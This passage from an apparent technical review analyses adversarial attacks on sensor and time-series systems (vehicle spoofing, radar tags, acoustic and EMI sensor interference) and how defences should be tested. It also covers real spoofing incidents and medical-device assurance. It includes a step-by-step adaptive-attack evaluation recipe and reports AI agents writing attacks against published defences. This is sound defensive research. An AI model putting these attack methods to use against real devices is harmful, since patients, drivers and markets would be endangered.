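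Resistance to spoofing also depends on the quality of the sensor fusion. Two other fusion programs, built for general robotics, were accurate only to within 1 to 2 metres, compared with about 5 centimetres for Apollo's. Even random false position fixes caused an off-road error in over 95% of attempts on those two, but in only 3.7% on Apollo's. A buyer who knows only that a vehicle uses sensor fusion therefore knows little about how well it resists spoofing.

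Memory and fusion help the defender when an attack has to keep suppressing correct evidence, such as by hiding a sign or a car, but they prolong an error when accepting one false input changes how the system treats later evidence. For example, a false sign stays in memory, a false speed misdirects the tracker, and a false position makes the lidar data look wrong. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri add in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that later stages act on the output of earlier ones with little human oversight, so fusion and path planning can amplify a perception error.

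None of the vehicle experiments followed an attack all the way from a physical change to the brakes or steering of a self-driving car:

| Study | Attack | Sensor data | Software tested | Effect on driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Physical signs | Live camera | Commercial cars | Not tested |
| Ma and colleagues | Physical patch | New video | Apollo | Simulated |
| Lou and colleagues | Physical objects | New lidar data | Research models | Planned path only |
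| Shen and colleagues | Computed | Recordings | Apollo | Calculated and simulated |
| Jia and colleagues | Computed | Recordings | Research models | Not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues | Computed | Recordings | Research models, Apollo | Simulated |

### Radar reflections

A car's radar sends out radio waves and detects their echoes. The delay of an echo gives the distance to an object, small differences in the echo between antennas give its direction, and a shift in frequency gives its speed. An attacker can distort all three measurements with a tag made of metamaterial, an engineered material that alters the waves it reflects. *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* cites tests in which such tags manipulated distance with 97% accuracy, angle with 96% and speed with 91%, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost of earlier methods.

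These are the highest physical success rates for any vehicle sensor covered here. A likely reason is that the tag alters the wave before it arrives, so the radar's filters cannot easily separate the false echo from a true one. But the percentages do not show how large the false readings were or whether a car reacted to them. An error in speed could matter a great deal. For example, a car 30 metres from an obstacle and closing at 10 metres per second has three seconds before impact, but the software will calculate six if the radar measures 5 metres per second.

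### Sound, electromagnetic interference and wearable sensors

The motion sensors in phones, drones and wristbands contain tiny moving parts. Sound at the right pitch can make them vibrate, and the sensor then registers movement that never happened. In 2015, Son and colleagues at KAIST in South Korea used sound to make one of two test drones lose control and crash. In 2017, Trippel and colleagues reported that sound could distort the output of about three-quarters of the 20 accelerometer models they tested, and they used it to add false steps to a Fitbit's count.

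Electromagnetic interference can similarly create false signals in heart devices, because the wires that pick up the heart's faint voltage also act as antennas. In 2013 Foo Kune and colleagues bench-tested implantable cardiac devices. In open air, a false signal sent from 1 to 2 metres away could stop a device from pacing or trigger a defibrillator shock. When they put the device and its wires in salt water to imitate the body, the range shrank to about 5 centimetres, so a test in open air alone would have greatly exaggerated the danger to patients.

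These attacks deceived sensors and simple circuits rather than neural networks. *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* reports severe failures, on recorded data, in networks that recognise activities from wearable motion sensors. The fast gradient sign method cut one network's accuracy from 95.1% to 3.4% and another's from 93.1% to 16.8%. Attacks carried over from one sensor to another at rates from 0% to 80%, depending on the type of sensor and its position on the body.

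The survey, published in January 2026, describes physical attacks on these wearable systems as "entirely unvalidated". The false Fitbit steps are consistent with this, because adding steps requires only a rough rhythm. Misleading an activity-recognition network as the computed attacks do would require a precise pattern that survives the sensor's filters and stays consistent across several directions of movement. The drop to 3.4% for a fall detector therefore describes what an intruder could do after gaining control of the data link, and is not evidence that someone across the room could do the same with a loudspeaker.

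## Tests of defences against attackers who know them

Most of the models in these experiments had no defence beyond the filters, memory and sensor fusion that engineers had added for other reasons. Researchers have also built defences specifically against adversarial examples and often report good results, but those results depend heavily on whether the attacker in the test knew about the defence.

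### Four kinds of defence

At each step of adversarial training, a program attacks the current model on a batch of recordings, then adjusts the model to label the attacked recordings correctly. Because the model keeps changing, the program has to compute new attacks each time. *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (Yi Han, 2025) found that this made training take 22 times as long.

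Detection leaves the model unchanged and adds a second program that looks for signs of tampering, such as the small spikes that gradient attacks tend to leave in a trace. If it finds any, the system can reject the input or raise an alarm. An attacker who knows what the detector looks for can avoid it, in this case by keeping the changes smooth.

A system can also add noise to its input, blank out random stretches or average neighbouring samples to try to remove an attacker's precisely calculated change. One such method, randomized smoothing, takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input and can come with a certificate of robustness.

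Cross-checking compares the signal with something the attacker may not control, such as a second sensor or a simple physical model. For example, the change in a car's satellite position should match its wheel speed. The check fails if the attacker alters both sources consistently or changes the signal slowly enough. Suppose an insulin system rejects any glucose reading that differs from the last by more than 20 mg/dL. If the patient's glucose is steady, an attacker who adds 10 mg/dL at every five-minute reading can push the value 60 mg/dL too high in half an hour without triggering the check.

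### Why old attacks flatter a new defence

A defence can block an attack method without making the model more robust. Suppose a heart monitor rounds every ECG sample to the nearest 0.05 mV before classifying the trace. A very small change almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent fails because it has no direction to follow. The model appears perfectly robust, but an attacker who knows about the rounding can still choose the values the model receives, because adding 0.05 mV to a sample always raises its rounded value by one step.

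Randomness can mislead a tester in the same way. Han argues mathematically that random alterations protect a model because the attacker calculates a change using one random draw and the model then makes another, so the change no longer points in the most harmful direction. This holds for an attacker who uses a single draw, but one who averages the gradient over many draws finds a direction that does harm on most of them.

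### An adaptive evaluation, step by step

Image researchers were the first to learn that defences need to be tested against attackers who know them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen defences that leading conferences had recently published. Their inventors had already tried to design attacks against them, but the attempts were incomplete. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that each attack needs to be tailored to the defence it targets.

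For a time-series model, such an evaluation could go as follows:

1. Write down the threat model. Assume that the attacker has the defence's code but cannot predict the random numbers it will draw.
2. Attack the whole system, including filters, scaling, model and detector, because a change that fools the model alone may not survive the filter.
3. If a step such as rounding blocks the gradient, run the real step on the signal but use a smooth approximation of it to calculate the direction of attack.
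4. If a step is random, average the gradient over many draws.
5. If there is a detector or cross-check, give the attack a single score that rewards a wrong output and penalises an alarm.
6. Run several different attacks, including a black-box one, from several starting points. Count a recording as correct only if the system gets it right under all of them.
7. Put every successful signal through the real system to confirm that it works and stays within the budget.

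Testers should suspect a flaw in the attack itself if a black-box attack beats a white-box one, as happened with the forecasting model TimeMoE, or if accuracy does not collapse when the perturbation budget is unlimited.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) shows how much steps 3 and 4 can matter. It tested AI agents on images of 60 web-shop pages. With JPEG compression as the defence, the agent was 40.0% accurate against an attacker who did not know the defence and 8.3% accurate against one who did. With random noise, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The drops may not be the same size for heart traces or prices, but smoothing and adding noise are just as common in defences for time series.

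Steps 2 and 7 matter because time-series systems process their input heavily. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) tested a network at the physics laboratory CERN that uses readings from two radiation monitors to help operators align a crystal, which steers stray particles out of the beam. The software rescales each window of readings to a standard mean and spread, and pads short windows with zeros.

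An attack that ignored both operations appeared to cut accuracy from 93.9% to 9.5%. When the researchers put the altered signals through the real system, accuracy was 76.7%, because many of the changes were impossible or stopped working. The same mistake can also make a model look more robust than it is. In another run, an attack that wasted changes on the padding left accuracy in the real system at 91.9%, while one that left the padding alone reduced it to 83.8%. Two standard software packages running the same attack with the same settings also gave different accuracies, 79.4% and 83.8%, a difference of about 13 of the 296 test windows.

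Simulated attacks must also be consistent across overlapping windows. If a model processes the last minute of data every second, each reading appears in 60 windows, but a real attacker can give that reading only one false value. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) builds attacks that meet this condition. A test that alters each window separately does not meet it, so it may overestimate what an attacker can do.

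*Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026) recommends that testers report the share of recordings that at least one permitted change can harm, and how concentrated the harm is. This matters because vulnerability can vary widely, as it did between patients in the glucose experiments.

Published defences have continued to fail. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Many defences are also hard to retest. Of 211 papers with public code, they could run the code from only 46, and the rest failed mostly because of outdated libraries and missing instructions.

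Their main experiment tested whether AI agents could tailor attacks to defences. The best agent had a success rate of 21% against 51 implementations of real image defences, and another reached 75% on 24 simplified teaching versions. Models have improved greatly since those scores were recorded in March 2025, so an adaptive attack probably now takes both testers and attackers much less expert time.

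### Results for time series

Han tested defences on the UCR archive against attacks that changed each reading by up to 0.1. One proposed defence applies a randomly chosen alteration to each input, such as noise, blanked stretches or smoothing. Another trains six models, five with one alteration each and one with none, and averages their outputs. Han compared these with adversarial training and with defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. The table gives results for the InceptionTime network under whichever of six standard attacks did the most damage to each defence.

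| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under the most damaging attack | Training time (no defence = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 43.7% | 1 |
| Adversarial training | 80.7% | 50.9% | 22 |
| Defensive distillation | 80.8% | 45.7% | 3.1 |
| One random alteration | 62.1% | 53.2% | 1.3 |
| Six averaged models | 83.9% | 54.3% | 6.5 |

The six averaged models did best on both measures and took less than a third of the resources to train that adversarial training did. Part of their advantage probably comes from averaging, which tends to raise accuracy even for undefended models. A fairer comparison would have included an average of several undefended models.

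None of the six attacks was designed for these defences. An attacker who knew about the averaging would combine the gradients of all six models over many random draws and might do much more damage. The figures for each defence also come from the single attack that did the most damage overall, whereas a real attacker can pick the best attack for each recording.

One result suggests that the attacks needed more tuning. The Carlini-Wagner attack defeated defensive distillation on images, but here the distilled network was still 57.1% accurate under that attack, compared with 45.7% under plain projected gradient descent. Han used one fixed value for a setting that attackers normally tune.

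Adversarial training is easier to test fairly because it adds no randomness or rounding to hide the gradient. Fink and colleagues trained their finished network further on attacked data, then attacked the new version with full knowledge of it. At the middle of three attack budgets, which allowed each reading to move by up to 12% of its channel's standard deviation, robust accuracy rose from 79.4% to 86.2%. At twice that budget, it rose from 39.2% to 57.8%. This is good evidence of a real gain, although they trained and tested with the same kind of attack, and a different kind might expose weaknesses that the training missed.

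Evidence on smoothing is less settled. Liu and colleagues attacked an anomaly detector by distorting the timing of its input. On one dataset, the attack cut the undefended detector's F1-score from 0.682 to 0.084. Under the same attack, the detector scored 0.761 with ordinary randomized smoothing and 0.948 with their own version. The attack dates from 2022, before their defence existed, so the test did not involve an attacker who knew the defence. The DTW certificate does not change the detector's answers, so it cannot explain the improvement. The gain more likely comes from their smoothing method, which takes the median anomaly score and removes some of the noise.

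Detectors can fail when the attack changes. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification* (2023) describes an attack that searches for the most influential points in a series and concentrates on them. On a dataset of arm gestures, the share of attacks that a detector caught fell from 90.9% to 6.8%. However, the attack fooled the classifier only 27.3% of the time.

### The survey of 127 papers

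*Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* has the broadest collection of figures. It covers 127 papers, selected from 847 records in five databases for work from 2019 to 2025 after duplicates were removed and the rest screened. Only 14 of these papers concern medical or financial data, and 15 concern defences. The survey also excludes the perception systems of self-driving cars, so it has little direct evidence on the three applications named in its opening lines. The reference list has 126 entries, including datasets and earlier surveys, so a reader cannot identify all 127 papers.

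The survey reports that defences lose 6% to 23% under adaptive attack. These are percentage points, as its own table makes clear. The relative losses, calculated here from the same figures, are larger:

| Defence | Standard attack | Adaptive attack | Loss in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 65% | 42% | 23 | 35% |
| Lightweight alterations | 58% | 35% | 23 | 40% |
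| Sensor cross-check | 82% | 64% | 18 | 22% |
| Certified self-ensemble | 68% | 62% | 6 | 9% |

The rows are not comparable. The cross-check row measures how often a detector was right, and the others measure how often a classifier was right. The adaptive attack on adversarial training used a larger budget than the training had, so any model would have lost some of the 23 points. The survey calls the table "preliminary" and does not give its dataset, budget or number of trials. It lists the lightweight defence as 92% accurate without attack, but Han reports 83.9% and 85.6% for the two networks tested and does not report an adaptive attack.

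The survey attributes the certified method's small loss, 6 points, to its guarantee. But it describes the adaptive attack as going beyond the certified radius, where the guarantee does not apply. The guarantee therefore does not explain the small loss, though the 6-point figure may be right.

For certified methods, the survey also reports a 15% to 30% loss of accuracy on clean (unattacked) data. It does not specify whether these are percentage points or relative changes, but the difference is modest. A model that starts at 90% accuracy would fall to 75% or 76.5%, respectively, with a 15% loss, and to 60% or 63% with a 30% loss. The survey cites one 2024 study for the range, but elsewhere gives that study's loss as 15% to 25%.

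The survey's average realism score of 1.7 is on a three-point scale. A paper scored 1 if the attacker could change the model's input directly and without physical limits, 2 if a simulated attack respected such limits, and 3 if the researchers had carried out the attack physically under realistic constraints. The survey's counts do not quite match the reported scores. It classes 89 papers as purely digital, 21 as digital with physical limits, and 17 as tested on hardware or in the field. Scoring those groups 1, 2 and 3 gives an average of 1.4, and a median of 1 instead of the reported 2. Either way, most of the literature gives attackers more access than they would probably have in practice.

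The researchers acknowledge that the experiments differed too much to be pooled statistically in a formal meta-analysis. The ranges they report are a rough guide to the literature, not estimates of how a defence would perform in a particular heart monitor.

### The proposed Temporal AutoAttack

AutoAttack, a standard test in image research, runs four attacks in turn and needs little tuning. The survey proposes a version for time series called Temporal AutoAttack (T-AutoAttack). Two of its attacks are forms of projected gradient descent that keep the changes smooth. They use different measures of error in case a defence hides one of them. The third attack searches for the smallest change, measured by DTW distance, that alters the output. The fourth is a black-box search that changes short stretches of the signal at random and keeps the changes that work.

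The survey proposes extra attacks that stay within the physical limits of motion sensors, WiFi sensing, radar and tracked body movement, and another set that targets reinforcement learning agents. It proposes no extra attacks specific to ECGs, glucose readings or order books. It suggests perturbation budgets of 0.01 to 0.1 for ECG and EEG signals, but none for prices. Testers would report clean and robust accuracy, false alarms, computing time and several other results, each with a margin of error, but the survey sets no pass mark.

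Nobody appears to have released an implementation. Newer work still uses older attacks as baselines. For example, *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) compares a new time-series attack with the fast gradient sign method and its multi-step version. The new attack trains a network to produce harmful changes in a single pass, which would reduce the computation needed to attack live signals.

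If someone builds T-AutoAttack, it would be most useful as a minimum test. Failing it would show that a model is weak, but a model that passes could still have a weakness that only a tailored attack would expose, as Tramèr and colleagues found with images. The survey acknowledges this and lists additional attacks for each type of defence.

### What lost accuracy means for a patient monitor

Defences often make a model worse at its ordinary task. *FrameShield* (2025), a paper on detecting unusual events in video, calls this trade-off "intrinsic to robust optimization in general". Results for time series are more mixed. The survey reports a loss of 5% to 15% from adversarial training, but Han measured losses of 1.6 points on one network and 0.7 on another. Fink and colleagues found no loss, and their network's accuracy rose by 0.4 points, a difference of one test window. Liu and colleagues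 found that smoothing raised F1-scores in 13 of 24 combinations of detector and dataset and lowered them in the other 11.

One likely reason for the variety is that attacked data can act as extra training data. This helps when genuine recordings are scarce, as they were at CERN, but less when the model has to ignore faint features that carry real information.

Even a small loss of accuracy can matter in a monitor that runs continuously. Suppose a heart monitor classifies every 10-second window of a healthy patient's ECG, or 8,640 windows a day, and wrongly sounds an alarm on 0.1% of them, about 9 times a day. If a defence lowers accuracy by 1.6 points, and the loss applies equally to normal windows, the false-alarm rate rises to 1.7%, or 147 a day, about one every ten minutes. A certified method that lowered accuracy by 15 points would bring the total to about 1,300 a day, or 54 an hour,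 and either rate would be unworkable on a ward.

A designer could require three abnormal windows in a row before the alarm sounds. The defended monitor would then give a false alarm about once every 24 days, and the certified one about 30 times a day, if errors were independent. The real rates would be higher, because a loose electrode or an unusual heartbeat affects many windows in succession. The rule also delays a genuine alarm by 20 seconds and could miss a short episode. Raising the alarm threshold likewise reduces false alarms but misses more events. Accuracy alone does not show whether a defence has added false alarms or missed events, so a manufacturer would have to measure the two separately, on long recordings from real patients.

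## Incidents, enforcement cases and surveys of practice

Defences reduce accuracy, take computing time and cause extra alarms, so a manufacturer or trading firm has reason to ask how often anyone attacks such systems outside the laboratory. In a computed adversarial example, the attacker uses the target model, or a substitute for it, to calculate a harmful change to the input. In a cruder deception, the attacker feeds an automated system false information without that calculation. Many of the best-known failures involved no attacker. Crude deception is common in navigation and trading, but no public record from either sector, or from healthcare, clearly documents a malicious attack with a computed adversarial example.

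### Satellite navigation and vehicles

The best figures are for aircraft. *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association IATA, reports that aircraft lost their GPS signal 28.1 times per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 times in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 times in 2025. The aircraft recorded these losses automatically, so the trend does not depend on pilots' willingness to file reports.

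Reported interference has grown faster than recorded signal loss. According to Aviación al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026), reports of jamming, which drowns out the satellite signal, rose 67% between 2023 and 2025 and reports of spoofing rose 193%, while the recorded rate of signal loss rose 43%. Pilots may have become more willing to report interference, but counts of signal loss can also miss spoofing, because a spoofed receiver doesn't always lose its signal. IATA is still developing a measure of spoofing for its recorded data.

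IATA considers spoofing more dangerous than jamming because crews notice jamming at once, while a false position may trigger no warning. It names military forces as the largest source of deliberate interference that seriously affects airlines, so many of the affected aircraft are probably not the intended targets. RNTF, a group that campaigns for backups to GPS, describes interference with Dutch aviation on 9 November 2026 in *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026) and suspects a Russian ship caused it.

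Interference also occurs far from war zones. *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, published by the US Government Accountability Office in November 2026, attributes more than 230 delayed departures around Dallas in 2022 to spoofing. It also describes a truck driver who accidentally disrupted GPS at Newark Airport in 2012.

The main effects so far have been delays, diversions and extra work for crews. According to IATA (2026), accidents in 2025 most often involved an aircraft scraping its tail, having trouble with its landing gear, leaving the runway or getting damaged on the ground. Pilots can fall back on radio beacons, inertial sensors and air traffic control, which a small drone or driverless car may lack.

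Signal interference also affects ships. In June 2025, during the fighting between Israel and Iran, the maritime analytics firm Windward counted about 970 ships a day with disrupted signals around the Gulf. Two tankers, *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn*, collided near the Strait of Hormuz that month. The United Arab Emirates blamed a navigational misjudgement, so interference is at most a suspected cause.

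The spoofing incidents in this section all used crude deception, and the jamming only disrupted signals. Nothing suggests that anyone timed false signals to exploit a fusion filter, as Shen and colleagues did on recorded data. However, their attack requires someone who can make a receiver report a false position, and the spoofing incidents show that such people exist.

The most instructive road case is the 2018 crash in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier track to predict her path. Ordinary sensor data, with no attacker involved, had produced the kind of tracking failure that Jia and colleagues tried to cause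 on purpose.

### Order spoofing, false news and faulty software

Prosecutors have won many cases against people who placed deceptive orders. In 2015 a Chicago jury convicted Michael Coscia, a futures trader, in the first US criminal trial for spoofing. In 2011 his programs had placed small genuine orders on one side of the order book and large orders on the other, then cancelled the large ones within a fraction of a second. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of the small orders traded but only 0.08% of the large ones. The scheme earned about $1.4 million in roughly ten weeks. In 2020 JPMorgan agreed to pay $920 million over spoofing in metals and US Treasury markets.

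These deceptions were cruder. Many traders and programs react predictably to a large order, so Coscia did not need a copy of anyone's model.

A Norwegian case comes closer to a black-box attack. Two day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, watched the public responses of a pricing program run by a firm called Timber Hill and worked out how it reacted to small trades in thinly traded shares. They did not break into the program and apparently used no optimisation. They moved its prices with a series of small trades, then traded in the opposite direction. An Oslo court convicted them of market manipulation in 2010, but higher courts acquitted them, ending with the Supreme Court in 2012.

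The role of spoofing in the "flash crash" is disputed. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points below its opening level, much of it within a few minutes, then recovered most of the loss. In September the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reported on a program that was selling 75,000 stock-index futures for an investment fund. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

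That rule created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. In one 14-second period, these traders accounted for about half of all trading but bought only about 200 more contracts than they sold.

In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from a house in London, with spoofing E-mini S&P 500 futures on 6 May 2010, the day of the flash crash. The CFTC alleged that his orders at times made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the book. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his plea did not settle what caused the crash. According to the authorities, his program had stopped about a minute before the steepest fall. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin later studied the order book and concluded that spoofing was very unlikely to have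 caused the crash.

The link between deception and price is much clearer in the case of 23 April 2013, when hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. S&P 500 shares lost about $136 billion in value within minutes and regained it almost as quickly. Both people and news-reading programs sold, and nobody has determined how much of the fall each caused. The hackers only had to steal a trusted account, which gave their claim the kind of credibility that influenced Wang and Saxena's trading program.

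On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of eight servers, and the eighth ran obsolete code that kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes the firm made some 4 million unwanted trades, and it lost more than $460 million. The failure involved no attacker or learned model, so robustness training could not have prevented it, but a working limit on total orders could have stopped it early.

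### Connected monitors and pumps

Medical regulators' many warnings about devices that an intruder could control describe weaknesses, not attacks. In January 2025 the FDA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that somebody could remotely take over certain patient monitors made by the Chinese company Contec. The monitors also sent patient data to an outside address. A 2017 recall covered about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers that needed a software update. The FDA knew of no patient harmed through either weakness, or through the one in Medtronic insulin pumps that it warned about in 2019.

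The documented injuries come from ordinary faults. In 2024 a phone app for Tandem's insulin pump kept crashing and restarting, which drained the battery until the pump shut down. The recall notice listed 224 injuries. The recalled glucose sensors that read falsely low are an even clearer example of a wrong signal hurting patients without an attack.

No adversarial attack on a medical model in clinical use appears to have been documented. Tuovinen and Halunen, in *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, searched six incident databases in November 2023 for deliberate exploitation of an AI component that caused proven harm. Six cases fully met their criteria, none of them medical. Four involved social media bots or content filters, one involved a facial recognition check in a Chinese tax system, and one involved a tampered software package. Another 27 partly met the criteria,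 and most of these were demonstrations by people without malicious intent.

Public documents about approved devices reveal little about how their models would perform under attack. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, audited the records of 691 devices. The records omitted the study design for 46.7% of devices, the training sample size for more than half, and patient demographics for 95.5%. Only 195 devices (28%) had a documented safety assessment before they went on sale.

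Newer summaries also have large gaps. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 devices authorised in 2024, and fewer than a fifth had complete published figures for sensitivity and specificity (the shares of sick and healthy patients a device classifies correctly). Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, list the gaps that earlier audits found in reporting on demographics, model development and clinical validation. Adversarial testing is not on that list, which suggests that auditors have rarely looked for it. Its absence from a public summary does not prove that no tests were run, because a manufacturer may have reported them to the FDA in confidence.

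### What practitioners report

Surveys could reveal attacks that never became public. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations (*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, 2020). Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems (*Machine Learning Security in Industry*, 2022) and, in a later study, what access outsiders had (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2023).

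| Survey | Sample | Relevant sectors | Completeness | Finding on evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, 2020 | 28 organisations | 5 in healthcare, 2 in banking | 25 gave a usable answer about their security tools | 2 chose adversarial examples as the most damaging threat |
| Grosse and colleagues, 2022 | 139 practitioners | 12.9% healthcare, 5% finance and insurance | 5 further forms were empty | 3 described evasion |
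| Grosse and colleagues, 2023 | 271 practitioners | 15.5% healthcare, 9.2% automotive, 4.8% finance and insurance | 201 answered every question | Outsiders had white-box access in 4.1% of cases and black-box access in 34.6% |

The researchers recruited for the two questionnaires through personal contacts, social media and online communities, so nobody knows how many people saw the invitation or what share of them replied. People interested in the subject may also have been more likely to reply.

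In the 2022 questionnaire, 17.3% of participants reported at least one circumvention, but many of them described data breaches or stolen computing power, or gave descriptions that matched nothing identifiable. Of the three evasion cases, one involved job applicants gaming a hiring system. In the other two, image recognition errors led autonomous vehicles to plan dangerous paths, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The survey therefore adds no clear example of an attack on a time-series model.

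The 4.1% figure for white-box access supports the complaint that researchers assume attackers know too much. Most practitioners' models allowed outsiders either no queries, fewer than 100 or an unlimited number, whereas many published black-box attacks need 100 to 1,000. But the questions covered only access that practitioners knew about, and an attacker can influence a model's inputs without an account with its owner, by pointing a transmitter at a sensor or placing an order on an exchange.

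In the 2020 interviews, 22 of the 25 organisations that answered lacked the right tools to secure their models, and only 6 of the 28 interviewed were ready to assign staff to the problem. No organisation chose physical adversarial examples as the most damaging threat. Kumar and colleagues suggest this may be because the sample included no makers of cars or drones. The study is ageing, but *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) modelled its industry interviews on it and still cites it as evidence that engineers lack security skills.

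### Whether an attacker would choose something simpler

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers pick the cheapest method that works, which is seldom an optimised adversarial example. In a real system, attackers also have to get past the filters, rules and account checks around the model. Defenders have limited budgets too, and money spent defending against rare attacks is not available for common ones.

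Their main evidence comes from a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages. The researchers looked through about 4,600 of them until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. The attackers had blurred or cropped logos and misspelled or removed company names, none of which required gradients.

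However, the sample contained only pages that the detector had classified with low confidence. It would therefore have missed any well-made adversarial example, which the detector would misclassify with high confidence. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can tell for certain from a finished page whether its maker used gradients.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the objection for network intrusion detectors, whose owners do not let outsiders query them. It concludes that most defences against gradient attacks have large drawbacks and little benefit in that setting.

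Incidents in hospitals and on roads also suggest that attackers can cause disruption by simpler means than crafting adversarial inputs. In 2024 criminals used ransomware against Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals. The attack forced hospitals to postpone more than 10,000 appointments, and one hospital trust later named the resulting delay as a contributing factor in a patient's death. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Similarly, an intruder who can command an insulin pump has a simpler option than manipulating the data its algorithm receives.

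One reply is that crude sabotage is easy to notice. People can see a cone on the bonnet or a locked computer, and a crew can tell that a receiver is jammed. Some attackers need to stay hidden, such as a person falsifying an ECG for an insurance claim. An unexplained command in a pump's log would raise suspicion, but if the attacker instead fed the pump a plausible false glucose reading, the record could show a device working as designed. This reply is persuasive for fraud and covert harm but not for extortion, where the attacker wants the victim to know about the attack.

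Attackers also have reason to use adversarial examples when they can reach many models through a shared signal, such as a news feed, without breaking into any of them. They can compute one universal perturbation and use it against every copy of a model, as Nehemya and colleagues did with stock prices. Scale is less of an advantage without a shared signal, because malicious software also spreads to many machines.

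*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that attackers can also search for weak points without gradients. A model that fails under a gradient attack may therefore also be vulnerable to attackers who don't use gradients.

The objection is weakest in markets, where placing misleading orders is often the simplest attack available. Coscia and the Norwegian traders both did this, using simple methods. The record supports Apruzzese and colleagues' account of how attackers work, but it does not support the conclusion that firms can ignore manipulated inputs. A test that used only gradient attacks would omit the order patterns and false position fixes that people have used.

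### What missing records can show

Tuovinen and Halunen give four possible reasons for finding so few cases: attacks are rare, victims do not report them, the reports never reach the databases, or a keyword search misses them. They suspect all four contribute. Apruzzese and colleagues had a similar result in August 2022, when they searched more than 1,600 reports in the AI Incident Database and found 2 for "evasion" and 6 for "adversarial machine learning".

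That database depends on submissions from journalists, users and researchers, as *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) explains. They can easily notice an offensive chatbot, but not so easily a heart monitor that misreads one altered trace, an error the hospital would probably record as a missed diagnosis or a faulty sensor.

The lack of recorded attacks on medical models is stronger evidence that few occurred if attacks are likely to be recognised and reported. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were 30 attacks and each had a 1% chance of being publicly recorded. The chance that none would be recorded is 74% (0.99³⁰). If each had a 20% chance, it would be about 0.1%. The lack of records is therefore weak evidence against rare, hidden attacks, but better evidence against a large wave of harmful ones. Regulators noticed the faulty glucose sensors once hundreds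 of patients had been seriously hurt.

The sectors differ greatly in how well they can detect and document manipulation. Exchanges store every order and cancellation with the trader's identity, and prosecutors can add messages and testimony about intent. The large number of spoofing cases in markets may partly reflect this evidence, so it does not prove that manipulation is more common there than in the other sectors. In US aviation, GAO found that the Federal Aviation Administration lacks tools to detect spoofing as it happens and can investigate only after somebody reports it.

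Owners of AI systems are often worse placed. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues listed logging, monitoring and forensics among the gaps. In the 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how detectable attacks on their systems were, but could not use the answers because they clustered so evenly around the middle of the scale. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked the most cost-effective improvements and put frameworks for responding to and reporting incidents third.

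An engineer investigating a suspected attack on an insulin controller would need more records than the dose the model chose. These would include the glucose readings as the controller received them, the version of the model and an independent measurement from about the same time, such as a finger-prick test. A mismatch between the independent measurement and the controller's reading would show that the reading was wrong. The engineer would need further evidence, such as a record of which device sent the reading, to tell whether a fault or an attacker had caused the error.

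## Assurance rules for medical devices

A manufacturer must argue that a medical device is safe before selling it, so the lack of recorded attacks on medical models does not determine what the manufacturer must test. Engineers call this structured argument and its evidence an assurance case. For a medical device, it draws on a risk analysis, proof of careful software engineering, an outside review and a plan for monitoring the device after sale. Under US and EU rules, each of these can cover an attacker who alters a heart trace or a glucose reading, but the rules do not specify how much alteration a model must withstand.

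### Building the case

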